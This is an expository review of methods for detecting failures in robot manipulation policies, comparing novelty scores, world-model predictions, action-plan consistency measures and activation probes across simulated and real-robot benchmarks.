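Xu and colleagues ran simulated tests on four tasks from Robomimic, a benchmark for robot arms: placing a square nut on a rod, moving a can between bins, passing a hammer from one arm to another, and assembling a frame from several parts. Each task had a normal version and one in which the outside camera jumped up 10 cm early in the rollout, as if somebody had bumped it. For the main type of policy, they tested the alarms on 1,000 normal and 2,000 bumped-camera rollouts per task.

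The hardware tests used two Franka arms on two tasks. In one, the arms folded a red towel twice and pushed it to a corner of the table. In the other, they stood up a fallen cup and wiped up the spill. The researchers made the towel task harder by pulling the towel away after the first fold, or by starting with a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula that no demonstration had included. In the spill task, they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. Since people had to supervise every attempt, each condition had at most 50 test rollouts. All the scores except the older plan-comparison method used a threshold that changed over the rollout. The researchers set this threshold from successful rollouts, aiming to keep the false-alarm rate to 5%.

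Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware, using whichever score turned out best in each condition. An engineer who has to pick one score in advance should expect somewhat less. With a balanced accuracy of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the laundry's alarm would catch only 57% of failures, or four or five of the day's eight.

The comparison between scores is more informative than the averages. Xu and colleagues ranked the scores on two accuracy measures in every condition, which gave 16 rankings in simulation and 12 on hardware. They also included STAC, a detector which compares overlapping action plans and comes from Agia and colleagues' Sentinel.

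| Score | In the top three, simulation (of 16) | In the top three, hardware (of 12) | First, hardware (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| RND | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Distance to nearest cluster | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| STAC | 9 | Not run | Not run |

The hardware rankings depend on very few failures. In one test with the green towel, only two of the 20 rollouts failed, so missing one halved the detection rate. The simulated rankings are more reliable, and in simulation the two learned scores clearly did better than cluster distance.

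They were also fast enough to use. On one graphics card, logpZO took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per time step. STAC took 1.45 seconds because it samples 256 action plans at every step, so the researchers left it out of the hardware tests. An arm that replans every fifth of a second can run logpZO in that time, but not STAC with that many samples.

The logpZO score often jumped when a person watching would expect it to, such as when the nut slipped from the gripper or the arms dropped the hammer. But Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. An alarm like that would detect that the robot had dropped a bottle of softener, but not that it had picked up bleach by mistake.

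### When novelty is not failure

All these scores measure how unfamiliar something is, and designers hope that unfamiliarity correlates with failure. Römer and colleagues object that a pure novelty detector raises an alarm in any new situation, including those the policy can handle. *PREFAIL* (2026), a paper on lifting and placing objects, says that such detectors tend to flag rollouts as failures early on. This makes sense if the unfamiliar object is in view from the start. The orange beach towel looks as strange in the first frame, before the arm has touched it, as in the last.

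In hardware experiments, Xu and colleagues set the thresholds under familiar conditions and then changed the scene. In some tests, most of the scores then flagged nearly every rollout, including the successful ones. They suggest that some of those successes should perhaps count as failures, since the arms were often slow or jerky. This is reasonable for a robot working near people, but for a laundry that only needs towels folded, the alarms would still be false.

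Missed failures are at least as serious as false alarms. A fold that lands three centimetres off may produce features well within the range of good rollouts, in which case no novelty threshold will separate the two. Making the alarm more sensitive would mostly add false alarms about harmless but unfamiliar objects, such as orange towels.

One response is to ignore novelty that cannot affect what the robot does. Römer and colleagues apply RND to the output of the policy's own encoder, which they freeze and build into both the target and the predictor. The policy chooses its actions from this output, so a poster on the laundry wall that doesn't change the output can't change the actions, and it doesn't trigger the alarm. They argue that anomalies in the encoder's output indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw images. Reusing the encoder also lets them train RND on a small dataset.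 Policies can often cope with a brief anomaly, so the researchers add up the score over a short window of recent steps. Their full system, FIPER, raises an alarm only if this total is high and the planned actions also look uncertain.

The quality of the policy's features depends on the encoder. FAIL-Detect's features also came from an encoder trained with the policy, and it still gave many false alarms when the scene changed. An encoder can respond strongly to a colour that doesn't affect the fold, or discard something important. If no demonstration required the arm to react to a hand, the encoder may barely register one, in which case both the policy and an alarm that relies on the encoder will miss it.

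### Finding the anomaly and asking whether it matters

Rolland and colleagues accept that an anomaly detector will react to harmless things, such as a fly landing on the table, so their system, FIDeL, adds a second stage that assesses each anomaly. FIDeL must first locate the anomaly in the image.

FIDeL divides each camera image into patches and uses a general-purpose vision network to compute features for every patch. From the demonstrations, it stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature for each patch and time step. To measure how poorly patch q of a new image matches stored patch p at time t, it computes cₜ(p, q), the distance between their features with each difference divided by the stored standard deviation. Features that vary a lot across the demonstrations therefore count for less, whereas plain cluster distance does not adjust for this variation.

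FIDeL then looks for the cheapest way to match all the patches at once, a problem known as optimal transport. Every patch has the same total weight, and γ(p, q) is the amount of weight that the matching assigns to a pair:

Wₜ = min over γ of Σ γ(p, q) · cₜ(p, q)

The anomaly score is the smallest Wₜ over all the time steps in the demonstrations. A towel lying a little to the left raises the score only slightly, because its patches can match towel patches elsewhere in the stored image. An arm working slowly also raises it only slightly, because the image can match an earlier moment. A spatula raises it much more, because its patches have nothing similar to match. Plotting the distance from each patch to its closest match gives a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

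If enough patches exceed their thresholds, FIDeL sends the current image, the heatmap, the best-matching moment from the demonstrations and a description of the task to a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images. The model then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

To test FIDeL, Rolland and colleagues recorded BotFails, a dataset of ten household and industrial tasks that includes both harmless anomalies (someone walking past in the background) and real failures (a spilled cup). They measured how often each method scores a random anomalous frame higher than a random normal one, where guessing gives 50%. FIDeL reached 70.5% on BotFails and logpZO 65.2%. On a soldering task that a learned policy carried out, they reached 86.7% and 82.6%. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images and is expected to rebuild strange ones badly,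 reached only 49.9% on BotFails. A person controlled the arm in all the BotFails recordings, so the soldering result is probably the better guide to how a policy fails.

Those figures count the detection of harmless anomalies as a success. When Rolland and colleagues counted harmless anomalies as normal instead, the share of normal soldering frames that FIDeL passed fell by 23 percentage points without its language-model filter. With the filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of the failure frames and passed 74.8% of the others. This is an improvement, but the figures count frames, not rollouts. If the robot stopped at the first flagged frame, an alarm that wrongly flags a quarter of harmless frames would probably interrupt most good rollouts.

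The filter dismissed a few real failures, and the language model needs so much computation that frequent false alarms would slow the monitor down. The flexible matching can also miss actions done in the wrong order. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong sequence, each image may still match some moment in the demonstrations.

### Predicting what should come next

An observation can be familiar but come at the wrong time. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for this case. It uses a world model, a network that learns how a scene changes in response to the robot's commands.

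Their network receives four successive compressed images and the next four commands. It learns from successful demonstrations to turn noise into the image that should follow those commands. To score a rollout, the alarm takes the image that actually followed and runs the flow backwards, with the earlier images and the commands as extra inputs. As in logpZO, the score is the squared length of the resulting noise, but here it measures whether the image is normal given the earlier images and commands, rather than whether it is normal on its own.

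The researchers tested it on picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and on pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt with a real da Vinci research robot. They used 320 failed rollouts covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful ones. For each task, the threshold was the highest score in 19 other successful rollouts. The table shows how many failures each alarm caught using the robot's wrist camera.

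| Failure | World model | logpZO | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle slips in the grip | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ring drifts sideways | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Camera freezes | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Blood on the lens (needle task) | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Shunt misaligned | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **All 20 kinds** | 95.6% | 61.9% | 42.2% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

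The world model's advantage is largest when each image looks normal but the change from one image to the next does not. For example, a frozen camera repeats a normal image while the robot receives commands to move. Without the commands as input, the same network caught only two of the ten freezes, and its overall detection rate fell to 83.4%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a dedicated check would be enough to catch a simple sensor fault like this, but no such check exists for a slipping needle.

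When the researchers used the same network to predict a single image and measured how far the real one differed from it, the wrist-camera detection rate was 19.7%, so good prediction alone does not explain these results. Several different images can be acceptable next steps, and the backward flow allows for all of them. The researchers suggest that comparing against one prediction penalises this normal variation.

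The view from a fixed camera was much less useful, with a detection rate of 46.2%. With this view, the alarm caught only three of the 20 needle-task rollouts that began from an unusual position, while logpZO caught 19. The world model predicts each image from earlier ones, so if the scene is strange from the start, it predicts a strange image. An alarm that sounds when either score is too high raised the fixed camera's detection rate to 64.1%, so each score catches some cases that the other misses.

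Several features of the test probably favour the detector. The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures deliberately, for example by opening the gripper or shifting the tissue. With the wrist camera, the alarm caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the failures the policy made by itself. A single operator recorded all the demonstrations. The false-alarm rate of 2.5% comes from two alarms in 80 successful rollouts, and the rate averaged 4.7% across four training runs of the same network.

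The test was stricter than most in that an alarm counted as a detection only if it came after the failure began. Detection came an average of 0.98 seconds after that. Blood on the lens took 0.07 seconds to detect and a dropped needle 0.44 seconds, but an unusual starting position took 3.44 seconds, during which the robot would carry on with the operation.

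## Detecting erratic action plans

An alarm can also monitor the policy's planned actions, which affect the outcome more directly than how unusual the scene looks. When the laundry arm replans, the unused part of its old action chunk is still suitable only if the scene has developed roughly as it did in training. If it has, the new chunk should begin much as the old one would have continued. But if the towel slips, the new chunk starts from a scene that the old one wasn't suited to, so the two chunks contain different actions for the same moments.

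Agia and colleagues liken this to the policy having an internal model of the world, whose errors appear as disagreement between plans. This is a hypothesis about why such alarms work, as their experiments tested only whether disagreement accompanies failure.

### Comparing plans for the same moments

Comparing one old plan with one new plan can mislead, because most current policies sample their actions. *SEAM* (2026), a paper on smoothing the joins between chunks, explains that each chunk starts from fresh random noise, so successive chunks can follow incompatible routes even when the observation has barely changed.

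STAC, the part of Sentinel that compares overlapping plans, avoids this problem by comparing whole batches of samples. Each time the policy replans, the alarm works as follows:

1. The policy draws a batch of chunks from the current observation. Agia and colleagues used 32 chunks in tasks with little choice of route and 256 in tasks with more.
2. STAC keeps the part of each chunk that overlaps in time with the previous batch.
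3. It calculates a statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one.
4. It adds D to a running total, which is the anomaly score.

One distance they use is the maximum mean discrepancy. With x and x′ for random plans from the old batch, y and y′ for random plans from the new one, and E for an average, it is:

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)], where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β)

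The function k measures the similarity between plans, which is 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by β. D is zero if both batches have the same distribution, however widely each is spread.

Suppose the laundry arm has to pass a detergent bottle, either 10 cm to its left or 10 cm to its right. For simplicity, each plan is just the gripper's sideways position as it passes, in units of 10 cm, so every plan is −1 or +1. With β = 1, two plans have a similarity of 1 if they pass on the same side and e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, if they pass on opposite sides. If the share of plans going left changes from p to q, the formula simplifies to D ≈ 1.96(p − q)².

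| Replanning | Steady arm: plans going left | D | Total | Wavering arm: plans going left | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 0 | 50% | – | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 10% | 1.26 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0.49 | 90% | 1.26 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0.49 | 10% | 1.26 | 4.08 |

With a threshold of 1, the alarm sounds at the wavering arm's third replanning and never for the steady arm. The steady arm is undecided at first, but this adds nothing to its score because the odds stay the same. Comparing single samples at that point would have shown a change of side half the time. The steady arm is penalised only for settling on the left, which is sensible.

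Agia and colleagues tested STAC on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot can approach a T-shaped block from several directions to push it into a target outline. STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. In another simulation, two robots folded the lids of a box whose size differed from those in the demonstrations. STAC caught 99% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 7%, while three scores based on image similarity flagged every successful rollout. STAC had a smaller advantage over other scores computed from the policy's outputs. One of these, which measures how well the policy's denoising network reconstructs its actions, caught every failure with a false-alarm rate of 6%. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, STAC caught eight of ten failures and gave one false alarm in ten successes.

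### Several good routes or no clear one

A simpler method measures how widely the action plans sampled for a single observation are spread, but spread can come from a choice between good options as well as from confusion. Variance, the best-known measure of spread, grows with the distance between samples, so two good routes on opposite sides of a bottle score worse than a loose cluster of plans that all head towards it.

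Römer and colleagues replace variance with entropy, which measures how many distinct options the samples are scattered over. Their score, action-chunk entropy or ACE, converts the planned actions into gripper positions. For each future step i in the chunk, it divides the space around the samples into cells and finds the share p of samples in each cell c. The size of a cell is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in the calibration rollouts. The score adds up the entropy, in bits, over all H steps:

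ACE = Σᵢ Eᵢ, where Eᵢ = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

In the bottle example, the policy might be sampled 32 times, with cells 1 cm wide. If, at a single future step, 16 samples lie 10 cm to the left and 16 lie 10 cm to the right, the standard deviation is 10 cm. Only two cells contain samples, each with a share of ½, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the policy instead has no clear plan and the samples spread evenly over an 8 cm band centred on the bottle, the standard deviation is only about 2.4 cm. The samples then fill eight cells with a share of ⅛ each, so the entropy is 3 bits. An alarm based on variance would sound for the two good options and miss the likely collision, whereas entropy ranks the two cases correctly.

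The score treats each future step separately because a histogram over whole chunks would need far too many samples. It also depends on how much the demonstrations varied. If the demonstrators folded towels in many slightly different ways, good rollouts will have high entropy too, which raises the threshold and lets more failures through.

ACE and STAC detect different kinds of erratic plan. At its third replanning, the wavering arm plans to go right in 90% of samples. This gives an entropy of 0.47 bits, lower than the 1 bit measured for the steady arm while that arm was undecided. ACE would miss the wavering because it doesn't compare one replanning with the last. But if the policy produces the same widely scattered plans every time, STAC's distance stays near zero while ACE's entropy stays high.

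### FIPER's two conditions

FIPER combines ACE, a measure of how uncertain the policy's plans are, with random network distillation. It sums each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues expect this to ignore an unfamiliar scene in which the policy still has a clear plan, as well as brief indecision in a familiar one.

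They tested it on three simulated tasks (pushing blocks into boxes of matching colour, stacking blocks, and PushT) and two tasks on real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). They caused failures by changing the size of the objects or their starting positions. They also twisted the rope about its own axis, which made it spring back after the robot put it down. This problem isn't visible in the first image, so an alarm based only on the starting scene would miss it.

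FIPER used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real one to train its observation score and set the thresholds. On average, its balanced accuracy was 78%, and it detected failures at 30% of the maximum episode length. It caught 92% of failures but had a false-alarm rate of 35%. At those rates, it would catch seven of the laundry's eight spoiled towels a day and cause about 137 needless stops.

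The average hides large differences between tasks. The table shows balanced accuracy for FIPER, for ACE alone and for the best of four earlier scores.

| Task (test rollouts) | FIPER | ACE alone | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (400) | 66% | 65% | 67% (logpZO) |
| Stacking blocks (800) | 73% | 73% | 75% (distance to nearest cluster) |
| PushT (300) | 71% | 71% | 71% (STAC) |
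| Folding a pretzel (20) | 85% | 82% | 67% (STAC) |
| Pushing a chair (20) | 96% | 80% | 92% (logpZO) |
| Average | 78% | 74% | 69% (logpZO) |

In all three simulated tasks, an earlier score did as well as FIPER or slightly better. When stacking blocks, plain cluster distance caught every failure, and did so at 19% of the maximum length against FIPER's 28%, though with more false alarms. Averaged over the simulated tasks, FIPER and ACE alone both reached 70%, so combining the two conditions added almost nothing. FIPER's advantage comes from the two real tasks, which had only 20 test rollouts each. In one of these, the pretzel task, ACE alone detected failures earlier than FIPER, at 13% of the maximum length rather than 33%.

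Methods with equal accuracy can also differ widely in how many failures they catch and how many false alarms they give. On PushT, STAC caught 49% of failures and gave false alarms in 7% of successes, while FIPER caught 98% and gave false alarms in 56%. For every method, the researchers chose the window length and type of threshold that worked best across these same tasks, so all the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

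STAC did much worse here than in its original tests, catching only 9% of failures in block sorting and 35% in block stacking. Römer and colleagues blame the moment when the policy settles on one of several options, which added 0.49 to the steady arm's score in the bottle example. If successful rollouts contain many such moments, the threshold has to be high enough to allow for them, so real wavering can score below it.

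### Running sums and sliding windows

How an alarm combines scores over time may matter as much as the scores themselves. Agia and colleagues use a running sum from the start of the rollout because it can detect slight jitter that never produces a large distance at any single step. But a running sum grows with the length of the rollout, and failed rollouts tend to be longer because the robot keeps trying until time runs out.

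Suppose a useless score adds exactly 1 to the running sum at every replanning. If good folds take at most 60 replannings and failed attempts run to a limit of 75, a threshold of 60 separates them perfectly, but the alarm always sounds at the 61st replanning, just as a timer would. Römer and colleagues found that running sums can improve accuracy but detect failures much later, and that they work best on tasks where failures last much longer than successes. STAC's balanced accuracy on PushT was over 90% in Agia and colleagues' tests, which used a running sum, but 71% in Römer and colleagues' tests, which used a window of 15 replannings on rollouts from the same dataset. The change from a running sum to a window may partly explain the drop.

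A sliding window drops old scores, so only recent problems can trigger the alarm. If the window is too short, one odd step is enough to trigger it. With a one-step window, the alarms flagged most successful rollouts. Longer windows reduce false alarms but delay detection. Römer and colleagues suggest short windows for surgery and longer ones for warehouses, where a misplaced object is rarely dangerous but a person has to check every alarm.

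In practice, a sliding window can amount to a running sum. FIPER's best windows were 25 and 50 replannings long, but no attempt at pushing the chair lasted more than 22, so the window never dropped anything in that task. The alarm still didn't act as a timer, because FIPER's threshold also changed over the rollout, so each total was compared with the totals of good rollouts at the same point.

### Perturbing the policy's weights

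Drawing more samples from a policy shows which actions it considers plausible, but not whether its training gave it good grounds for them. A policy that learned from too few examples can still produce the same action every time. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore vary the network itself. They start from a standard way of splitting the variance of an action a, where θ stands for the network's weights:

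Var(a) = E[Var(a | θ)] + Var(E[a | θ])

The term E[Var(a | θ)] measures the variety of actions that remains when the weights are fixed, such as the choice between left and right. The term Var(E[a | θ]) measures how much the average action changes between sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well. Researchers call this second quantity epistemic uncertainty, and more training data can reduce it. They usually estimate it by training several networks and comparing their outputs, but this takes a lot of compute for a VLA with billions of weights.

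Lee and Har's method, PFD, makes slightly altered copies of one trained network instead. It changes selected weight matrices W by adding a small random matrix:

ΔW = (σ/√d) · A · Bᵀ

Here d is the number of inputs to the layer, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers. They have 64 columns, whereas altering every weight independently could require up to 2,048, so they take less storage. The setting σ controls the size of the change. PFD runs the original network and four altered copies on the same observation, all starting from the same random noise, so any difference between their actions comes from the weights. Each copy keeps its alterations for the whole rollout. The score is the variance between the five predicted chunks, averaged over the last five replannings. The robot carries out only the original network's actions.

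The idea is that the training data firmly determine the action in familiar situations, so copies of the model with slightly different weights should choose nearly the same action. The copies should disagree in a situation that training barely covered.

Lee and Har tested PFD on 6,000 simulated rollouts of a VLA called π0.5, with the objects moved, the surroundings altered or the objects' appearance changed. The VLA carried out each chunk in full before replanning, so there was no overlap for STAC to compare. PFD scored a random failed rollout above a random successful one 86.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% for ACE and 81.4% for plain variance between samples. It beat plain variance in all 12 groups of tasks, which supports the idea of changing the weights rather than the noise. PFD's lead over ACE is less clear, since each did better in six groups. ACE also had only five samples, whereas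 Römer and colleagues used at least 30.

After a real robot had learned to put a green cup in a box, the researchers replaced the green cup with a black one. PFD scored 86.2% and ACE 71.6%, but random network distillation did best with 94.8%. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be a better sign of failure in a simple, single-task setting.

PFD needs no extra training, but choosing σ requires some failed rollouts. The best value in simulation was 0.6. For the real robot, the researchers compared several values on 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts and chose 0.1. A value of 0.3 scored 40%, which is worse than guessing. Copying the value from simulation might therefore produce a useless alarm.

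### The cost of extra samples

These batches and copies take computing time, so Xu and colleagues left STAC out of their hardware tests. Römer and colleagues consider ACE's computing load acceptable for their small policies on a powerful graphics card, but warn that ACE could be hard to run on mobile robots.

Large VLAs can save some of this work. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) uses the spread between samples to decide when a VLA needs a closer look at part of an image. It processes the images and instruction once and shares the result among all the samples, so only the final stage, which turns noise into actions, has to run again for each one. Even so, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, found that neither STAC nor ACE could run in real time on a VLA with 32 samples, even without counting the shared stage. They also point out that a slow alarm can cause failures,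 because the arm then acts on older images. PFD can share even less, since on π0.5 it alters the layers that process the images and instruction, so its five versions have to repeat most of that work.

Seligmann and colleagues' own score avoids the extra samples by comparing the single chunk that the robot is about to use with the previous one. It averages the difference in planned gripper position over the overlap and divides it by the speed of the movement, because a 1 cm change of plan matters more when the arm is slowly placing a block than when it is crossing the table. It then smooths the result:

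new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest difference

A single disagreement of size 1 therefore adds only 0.1 to the score, and its effect fades over later replannings. If the same disagreement occurs at every replanning, the score reaches about 0.65 after ten. Smoothing thus partly serves the same purpose as STAC's large batches, because occasional changes of route have little effect on the score unless they keep happening. Seligmann and colleagues found that good detection required this heavy smoothing.

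Tests on real robots compared the scores by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for an alarm that catches every failure with no false alarms. On a task requiring precise handling of blocks, the single-sample score reached 0.95 with π0.5, against 0.84 for STAC and 0.60 for ACE. On a task with cups, where the demonstrations showed several valid approaches, it scored 0.60 and STAC 0.61, so using one sample made little difference even where sampling noise should have hurt most. On a long task involving a drawer, however, it did worse than STAC when both were used with π0.5, at 0.62 against 0.72.

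Engineers who also have recordings of failures can train a detector on labelled successes and failures. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) feeds a small neural network the disagreement between successive single chunks and the overall size of the planned movements, since oversized corrections often precede failure. The network adds about 3 milliseconds per prediction. Because it needs labelled failures, it lacks the main advantage of STAC and FIPER, which need only successes.

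### When the policy is confidently wrong

STAC checks whether successive plans agree, ACE whether the samples from one moment agree, and PFD whether slightly different networks agree. None of these scores compares the plan with the task, so the arm that smoothly folds a worker's jacket can pass all three tests. Its samples fall into a few cells, so ACE's entropy is low. If hundreds of demonstrations showed the arm folding any cloth on the table, small changes to the weights won't change that behaviour.

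Experiments confirm the weakness. STAC caught only 44% of failures in Agia and colleagues' tests where the policy mostly failed by stalling, drifting off or otherwise making no progress. In one group of tasks, Lee and Har moved the objects, and the VLA succeeded in only 21% of rollouts. ACE ranked a failed rollout above a successful one just 42.8% of the time, so failures tended to score as less erratic than successes. A plausible explanation is that the VLA repeated memorised movements towards the objects' old positions. PFD did better, at 64%, but this is still a weak signal. It can nevertheless catch some errors of this kind. In another group, the robot put a bowl where the plate had been in training, and PFD's score crossed the threshold before the robot failed.

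FIPER is especially vulnerable to confident mistakes because it requires two signs of failure before raising an alarm. If the laundry arm picks up bleach instead of softener, the observation score may rise because no successful rollout contained a white bottle. But if the arm's action plans for pouring are consistent, the entropy stays low and FIPER raises no alarm.

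## Reading the policy's internal activations

A policy can carry out a mistake smoothly while its internal activations differ from those in a good rollout. *SAFE* (2025) describes a simulation in which OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, missed its grasp but still went on to the placing movement. A detector monitoring the model's activations raised an alarm, although it had never been trained on that task.

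A VLA passes its images and instruction through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, which researchers call activations, and only the last stage turns them into movements. A probe is a small model that estimates something about the rollout from the activations. It can be a classifier, which estimates whether the rollout will fail, or a regressor, which estimates a quantity such as the share of the task that remains. The simplest probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results.

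Training a probe does not change the policy. The probe reads activations the policy already computes, so SAFE's adds less than a millisecond per prediction. By contrast, drawing ten action samples instead of one, as a reduced version of STAC does, makes the VLA π0 about 1.5 times slower.

### From one label to a score at every step

SAFE learns from rollouts that somebody has labelled as successes or failures. Nobody has to mark when a failure began. The main version, SAFE-MLP, works as follows:

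1. Each time the VLA replans, SAFE takes the activations of the final layer, just before the network converts them into movements.
2. It pools them into one list of numbers, e. The researchers tried several ways of doing this and kept the one that worked best on spare rollouts of the training tasks.
3. A small network turns e into an output between 0 and 1.
4. The score sₜ is the sum of all the outputs up to step t.
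5. Training minimises the sum of t − sₜ over the steps of failed rollouts, plus the sum of sₜ over the steps of successful ones.
6. Successful rollouts of the training tasks set a threshold, which changes over the rollout.

Step 5 pushes every output in a failed rollout towards 1, including outputs from before anything went wrong. Similar early steps also occur in successful rollouts, where training pushes the output towards 0. The output should therefore rise mainly where failed rollouts start to differ from successful ones. But each output is also included in every later sum, so training gives the most weight to the earliest steps, which usually contain the least evidence.

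A second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. It outputs a single score between 0 and 1, without the running sum.

The usual measure in this work is AUROC, the chance that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50%. The researchers tested SAFE on three VLAs in Libero-10, with three of the ten tasks held out, and on a version of π0 in another simulator. SAFE-MLP averaged 81.4% on the training tasks and 78.0% on the unseen ones. SAFE-LSTM averaged 82.3% and 77.0%. The best alternative on unseen tasks reached 73.9% by comparing the activations with their nearest neighbours from successful and failed rollouts. So much of the performance comes from the activations and the failure labels, and SAFE's trained network adds about four points.

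The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real Franka arm running π0-FAST, and held out three tasks at a time. SAFE-MLP again performed best.

### Estimating progress instead of failure

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, train a linear probe with about 2,000 weights to estimate how much of the task remains. It needs only successful demonstrations, which supply their own labels. At step t of a demonstration that lasts T steps, the remaining share is 1 − t/T. During a rollout, the alarm compares the probe's estimate r with the share that would remain in a successful rollout of average length μ:

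score = r − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose a good towel fold takes 50 replannings on average, and the arm is stuck with half the work left. At replanning 40, only a fifth should remain, so the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and it keeps rising while the arm is stuck.

The researchers trained the progress probe on 300 successful demonstrations of six tasks in VLABench, a simulated benchmark, and tested it on 600 rollouts of π0.5, half of them failures. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probe caught 64% of failures. SAFE-MLP caught 77% and SAFE-LSTM 72%, but their training data also included 300 failed rollouts. Halfway through the episode, the probe had caught 19% of failures, SAFE-MLP 8% and SAFE-LSTM 37%.

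The progress probe's AUROC fell only from 90.9% to 90.0% on unseen tasks, averaged over all 20 ways of holding out three of the six tasks. In the same test, the novelty score logpZO, computed from the same activations, fell from 90.4% to 63.4%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how well the score separates failing time steps from normal ones in 120 rollouts of six tasks on a real Franka arm. They report an average of 78%, although the six task figures in the same table average 72%. The probe did worst on pouring coffee beans without spilling them, at 26%, much worse than guessing. Versions of the probe that had not trained on pouring reached 84% on it. With only ten failures per task, either figure could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans take up so little of the image that the activations barely change.

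### Finding when a failure begins

Two other papers from 2026 object that SAFE gives a whole rollout one label. If the laundry arm folds well for 59 steps and drops the towel on the 60th, SAFE trains on the 59 good steps as examples of failure.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, still use only whole-rollout labels but ask less of them. The first part of their training loss compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one:

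loss = max(0, m − highest failed score + highest successful score)

The probe is a recurrent network. The first part of the loss is zero once the failed rollout's peak is higher by a margin m, wherever in the rollout the peak occurs. The second part finds the point where each failed rollout's score rises most sharply and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

For OpenVLA, the sharpest rise came on average 42% of the way through failed rollouts. GPT-5.2, which annotated the videos, put the start of the failure at 40% on average, and human raters accepted 91% of its annotations. The averages could match even if the times in individual rollouts did not, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, replacing the new losses with one label for every step lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 points.

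Park and colleagues used 500 simulated rollouts per VLA, covering seven training tasks and three unseen ones. They also used 320 rollouts of eight tasks on a real xArm 6. They averaged their results over three threshold settings and didn't report a detection rate at any single false-alarm rate. For π0 on unseen tasks in simulation, balanced accuracy was 89.2% and plain accuracy 92.1%. If π0 succeeded on those tasks about as often as it did overall (84%), the alarm must have caught roughly 85% of failures, with about a 7% false-alarm rate. For the laundry arm, that would mean 27 needless stops a day. On the real robot, balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was 91% for moving cubes and 97% for kitchen objects, with 40 rollouts each.

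*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) has people mark the start of failure in only 15% of rollouts. The probe first trains on rough labels, which a program calculates from the disagreement between successive action chunks and the size of the planned movements. The researchers then hand-label every step of the rollouts on which the probe is least certain.

The rough labels can be badly wrong. For π0 on unseen tasks, a probe trained on them alone had an AUROC of 31% for distinguishing failing steps from normal ones, meaning it usually gave normal steps higher scores. π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans stay consistent and the failing steps get low labels. Training on the hand-labelled rollouts raised the AUROC to 90.5%, but only to 78.3% when the researchers chose those rollouts at random.

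### Training on the steps before a failure

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion about early steps. They train their probe, VLA-TuG, on the steps leading up to a failure and leave out everything after it. They argue that later steps only teach the probe to recognise a rollout that has already failed, when an alarm is too late.

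VLA-TuG's label appears to reach back to the start of the rollout, so it includes steps that Park and Ma would consider mislabelled. Who is right probably depends on what caused the failure. The earlier steps contain a warning if the laundry arm drops a towel because it approached at a bad angle, but not if the towel slips by chance. On Libero-X, a large set of simulated tasks, VLA-TuG's label gave better early detection than three alternatives, including labelling the whole rollout.

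The probe works on two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. It averages the activations separately for the outside camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, and joins the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network turns the sequence of lists into a failure score, and a second output classifies the failure as one of ten types, such as grasping, placing or making no progress. The dataset has 3,180 rollouts from 228 simulated and eight real tasks. A Gemini model labelled the failures from video for about a cent each.

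Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the alarm sounds no later than the failure. Their main score is the detection rate averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. An alarm that picked rollouts at random and sounded at the first step would score 20%. On Libero-X, VLA-TuG scored 67.8% on training tasks and 39.0% on tasks that required a skill missing from training. On the real robot, the score fell from 47.6% to 25.8% when the task was new, which is hardly better than the random alarm.

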